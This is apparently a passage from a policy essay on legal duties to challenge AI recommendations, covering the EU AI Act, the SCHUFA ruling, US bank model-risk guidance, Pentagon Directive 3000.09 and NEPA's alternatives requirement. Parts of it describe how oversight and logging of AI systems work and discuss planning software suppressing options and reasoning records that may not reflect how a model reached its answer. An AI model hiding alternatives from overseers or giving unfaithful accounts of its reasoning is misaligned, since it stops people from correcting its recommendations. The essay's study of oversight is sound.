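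The task was easy, so the AI had little to offer. A warning might be more valuable with a system that people need. All the AI's errors occurred in one recognisable kind of sample, which the general warning did not identify. An organisation that knows where its software fails could warn people about those specific cases or withhold recommendations in them, instead of asking people to stay alert in every case.

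## Legal and institutional duties to challenge a recommendation

An organisation that voluntarily adopts a warning or a second review can drop it when time runs short. Laws and supervisors' rules are harder to drop, but their requirements differ considerably. Suppose software recommends that a division cross a river at the northern bridge. If a rule requires a person to be present, an officer complies by clicking "approve". If it requires her to be aware of automation bias, a training course may be enough. If it requires that she can challenge the recommendation, she also needs time, evidence and the standing to get the plan changed. If it requires alternatives, someone has to present her with another option, such as the southern ford.

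European and American rules on AI mostly require people only to be aware of automation bias or to challenge a recommendation. The clearest duties to consider alternatives come from older American laws on intelligence and the environment, which were not written with AI in mind.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to build those the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

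The article covers awareness of automation bias and the ability to challenge a recommendation, but it doesn't require the system to show alternatives. A credit system that displays one recommendation beside an override button could comply. A lawyer might argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system without knowing which options it filtered out, and a court might agree, but that requirement isn't in the text. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which wouldn't include a recommendation that merely earns a bank less money.

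Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The requirement doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also allows both people to rely on the same evidence.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The rules cover a bank that uses a person's credit score for mortgages, but not a pension fund's optimiser, because it evaluates assets rather than individuals, or a system that scores only companies, as in most trade credit.

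None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems already on the market unless their makers change the design significantly.

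Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act still excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" matters because many models have several customers. The Act could apply to a language model when a bank uses it to assess borrowers, but not when a defence ministry uses the same model to plan a campaign.

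### Providers and deployers

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act places its explicit duty on automation bias on providers, who are the wrong party or at least not the only right one. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but how far people rely on a system also depends on the workload, training and working environment, which are controlled by deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. A software company can't stop a bank from giving a loan officer 200 files a day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each.

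Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read it together with Article 14, which does, and hold deployers responsible for the causes of bias they control. That is a sensible reading of the law, but deployers can't yet point to a court that has adopted it.

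Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one sentence about automation bias in a provider's manual is not enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective, so measures should make over-reliance less likely. Experiments on warnings have had mixed results, so such a sentence would be a weak defence if a court accepted their view.

Providers might also protect themselves by making the software express doubt about everything. Overseers would then override more good recommendations, which would hurt the bank and applicants who should have received a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 names automation bias but no other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion. They suggest this could reflect a choice to tolerate some human error rather than let decision-making power shift to machines. But they find hardly any explanation in the Act's legislative history, so their suggestion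 is a reconstruction of what lawmakers might have meant.

Proving a breach of the duty to challenge a recommendation would be difficult. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of a system's errors and a biased one misses 60%. The biased reviewer is only three times as likely to miss any given error, so a single miss is weak evidence of bias. Missing five errors out of five is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely for the biased reviewer. Investigators therefore need records of many decisions and need to know which recommendations were wrong.

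People sometimes disagree about whether a recommendation is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. An overseer could still reasonably consider the selection fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If she accepts the list, no one can tell from the numbers whether she thought about it.

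Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told and how quickly they decided. Time stamps showing that an overseer spent ten seconds on each loan file would be useful evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the legal test can change with the research.

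### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for lenders to avoid rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign every refusal. The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that gives lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

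Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that lenders refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

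The Court was worried that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender, which had made one, would generally be unable to explain the score. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. A fully automated decision is allowed if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

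The Court's reasoning comes close to the distinction between formal and effective approval, because the Court considered how much the score influenced the outcome as well as who signed the letter. But it set no percentage for "strongly", and loan officers may agree with a score because it is usually right. A regulator could therefore learn more from files in which the score conflicted with other evidence than from the overall rate of agreement.

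Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, unlike the AI Act's delayed duties. It lets a loan applicant challenge a refusal, but it doesn't oblige the bank to tell her that it would have approved a smaller loan. It also protects only individuals, so it doesn't help pension trustees who receive a bad portfolio recommendation.

### Effective challenge in American banks

In 2011, American banking supervisors issued guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It asked banks for effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and standing to change it. It also recommended benchmarking, which compares a model's inputs and results with estimates from other data or models. JPMorgan adopted its flawed London Whale risk model less than a year later, so the guidance evidently didn't guarantee good practice.

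On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management. They also rescinded older instructions on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A model's developer has the expertise but may not be independent, while a junior analyst in another department may be unable to get anything changed.

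Benchmarking also remains one of several ways to test whether a model is sound. A benchmark gives a second estimate of the same quantity, not a different course of action, so benchmarking only resembles a duty to present alternatives. Two models could agree on the risk of selling a bond portfolio without anyone asking whether to keep it. Effective challenge also concerns the model throughout its life, so reviewers can approve a sound model without ever seeing a particular recommendation that a committee receives from it.

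The new guidance is weaker. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's older statistical credit model but not a chatbot that drafts an investment recommendation.

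The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, which seems a slight weakness given the spreadsheet errors at JPMorgan. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model as a whole would probably still be covered, because it rested on statistical theory.

There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since a small bank with one simple model doesn't need the controls of a global trading house, and banks held to a fixed checklist may do little more than complete it. The guidance also covers risks that several models share, such as common assumptions or data, but only for models within one bank. It provides no way to find out whether ten banks are exposed to the same vendor's mistake.

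It acknowledges that vendors may not reveal their models' code, data or methods, but still recommends that banks understand and monitor the models they buy. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components, on matters such as permitted uses, human oversight and recovery from failures. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for the most consequential uses, examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.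 It warns banks that simply naming a human reviewer may not be enough.

These criteria resemble the conditions for effective approval of a military strike. The framework also sorts uses into four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Consequences matter more than technical sophistication. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* cites the example of a simple program that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

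That ranking is sensible for theft or a mistaken payment, but it may underrate option suppression, because an internal draft can determine which options a board discusses. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firms' accounts mention no duty to present competing options.

### Military policy

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not specify what levels are appropriate. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out targets to an operator or rank them by priority. The same function can therefore be covered by the directive when it is part of a missile launcher but not when it runs in separate planning software.

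Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise this gap and want the Pentagon to extend the directive. They propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage, and lawyers would review the systems as they review other means of warfare. The armed forces would keep readable records of a model's reasoning and train commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

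A named person gives investigators someone to question, but reviewing 1,000 targets at each of four stages, at five minutes per review, takes about 333 hours of staff time. That time may be justified if it prevents a strike on a school, but a commander who wants all 1,000 targets on the first day will need many more reviewers or a shorter list.

Records of reasoning would help after a failure, but only if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise that they may not, and want the Pentagon to consider requiring "faithful" records when it buys a system. Their recommendations don't include a duty to show alternatives. The Pentagon could add one to the same amendment, for example by requiring planning software to display the best rejected option and the reason for rejecting it.

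The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI, and it sets up a body that can waive requirements not found in statute. In principle, these waivers could affect safeguards that exist only as department policy. Supporters can reply that slow approval also leads to deaths if an enemy fields better tools first. That is a good reason to remove pointless paperwork, but not to remove a check on whether a target file is current.

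The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI systems, including systems that aren't weapons, to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and states can satisfy the clause with training as poor as the rote drills that Patriot crews received.

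The mandate for talks on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention runs to the end of 2026. The 2025 negotiating text calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A system that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval would probably fall outside that description. States could therefore agree to the whole text and still let staffs approve strikes when the system offers only one option.

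### Laws that require alternatives

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Section 1017 required the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process for testing the information and conclusions in intelligence reports through alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis. The director also had to make a particular person or office responsible for it.

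The section applies only "as appropriate", so the agencies have considerable freedom to decide when an alternative is worth the effort. Under a later, more detailed directive on analytic standards, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

This duty applies to assessments of what may be true, not to decisions about what to do. It could still have helped with the false report on the Chinese ship by making a reviewer consider whether the cargo was civilian. It would have helped little at Minab if staff treated the target file as a routine database entry rather than an analytic judgment.

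Environmental law is a closer match for the planning problem. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Since a 2023 amendment, the statement must cover a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the project's purpose, and analyze the environmental harm from taking no action where that is an alternative. An agency planning a new highway might compare two routes, widening an existing road, and building nothing, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

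Lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act provide good examples of compliance in form only. In *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), the agency's review of a land exchange compared no action with two nearly identical versions of the exchange. The appeals court found this range inadequate. A planning program can produce similar near-duplicates by changing a start time.

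An agency can also exclude alternatives by defining its purpose narrowly. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps had considered only ways to supply two water users in southern Illinois from a single source. The court objected that the Corps had never examined whether two separate sources might do as well. The Corps's statement of purpose had ruled out that option in advance, as a hard constraint does in planning software.

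Courts sometimes accept a narrow set of options. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), aviation officials had studied only two options in detail, approving an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, or doing nothing. The court accepted this because the project's stated purpose was to help Toledo establish a cargo hub, which airports in other cities couldn't do. An overseer reading those two options would have learned little about whether Toledo was the right place for the hub.

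These cases show that agencies sometimes fill a list with poor alternatives and that outsiders can sometimes stop them. They don't show how often this happens, because courts examine only the reviews that somebody can afford to challenge. Token alternatives in intelligence reports are even harder to count because most of the reports are secret. An analyst could write her conclusion first and then add a paragraph about a weak rival explanation, and few people outside her agency would know.

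NEPA's duty to consider alternatives has also become harder to enforce. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations on how agencies should compare alternatives, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts must defer substantially to agencies, including on how deeply to examine a project. Critics of strict review were right to raise concerns about delay. Full environmental statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, according to the White House's environmental council. Comparing alternatives was only part of that work, but a targeting cell clearly needs a much shorter process.

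### Enforcement

Outsiders could challenge the nearly identical alternatives in the Forest Service's environmental impact statement because the statement was public. Most records of AI recommendations are not public, so enforcing a duty to challenge those recommendations depends on who has access to the records.

| Rule | Who can inspect the records | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, credit scoring from December 2027 | National authorities, usually the financial supervisor for banks | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
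| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities; applicants can ask how the decision worked | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and compensation |
| US model-risk guidance | Bank examiners | Nothing for departing from the guidance alone |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and its overseers in Congress | Mainly action inside the department |
| Section 1017 | Intelligence agencies and congressional committees | Mainly pressure from Congress |
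| NEPA | Anyone, for the published statement | A court can order the agency to redo its review |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page explains that the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. The text quoted by activeMind.legal lets financial institutions meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it makes the Act's protection depend on how thoroughly those rules address automation bias.

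Six months may also be too short for lending. A borrower can default years into a mortgage, and by then a bank that met only the minimum requirement may have deleted the record of who approved the loan and how quickly. But the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on a longer one.

The Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically require them to list rejected options. An inspector could use the recommendation, the officer's response and the time between them to look for signs of automation bias. But she couldn't detect option suppression from those entries, because they wouldn't include the options the system had left out.

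US bank examiners are already asking about such records. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) describes questions about human oversight and "kill switches" in routine examinations. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October supervisors were also asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions and whether people were still involved in important ones. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Examination findings are generally confidential, so outsiders can't tell how good the banks' answers were.

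Examiners' power to act on a bad answer is in dispute. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the three banking agencies to withdraw policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. If examiners could only ask questions, a badly run bank could ignore them, though a well-run bank might still improve in response.

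Regulators tend to impose penalties after the damage is done. JPMorgan paid American and British regulators about $920 million over the London Whale trading loss, more than a year after it occurred. In the EU, the AI Act will require reports of serious incidents, which it defines as death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongly refused loan would count only if the refusal broke fundamental-rights law, for instance by discriminating, so a bank could follow bad recommendations and turn away thousands of creditworthy customers without having an incident to report.

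Military failures get the least outside scrutiny. No independent regulator can demand Maven Smart System's logs the way a financial supervisor can demand a bank's. Congress can demand them, but it may have to wait, as it has for the report on Minab. A law could require the armed forces to keep records of AI recommendations, rejected options and approval times, and to give them to a named inspector within a fixed period after a suspected error. This would at least stop the department under investigation from deciding when anyone sees the evidence.
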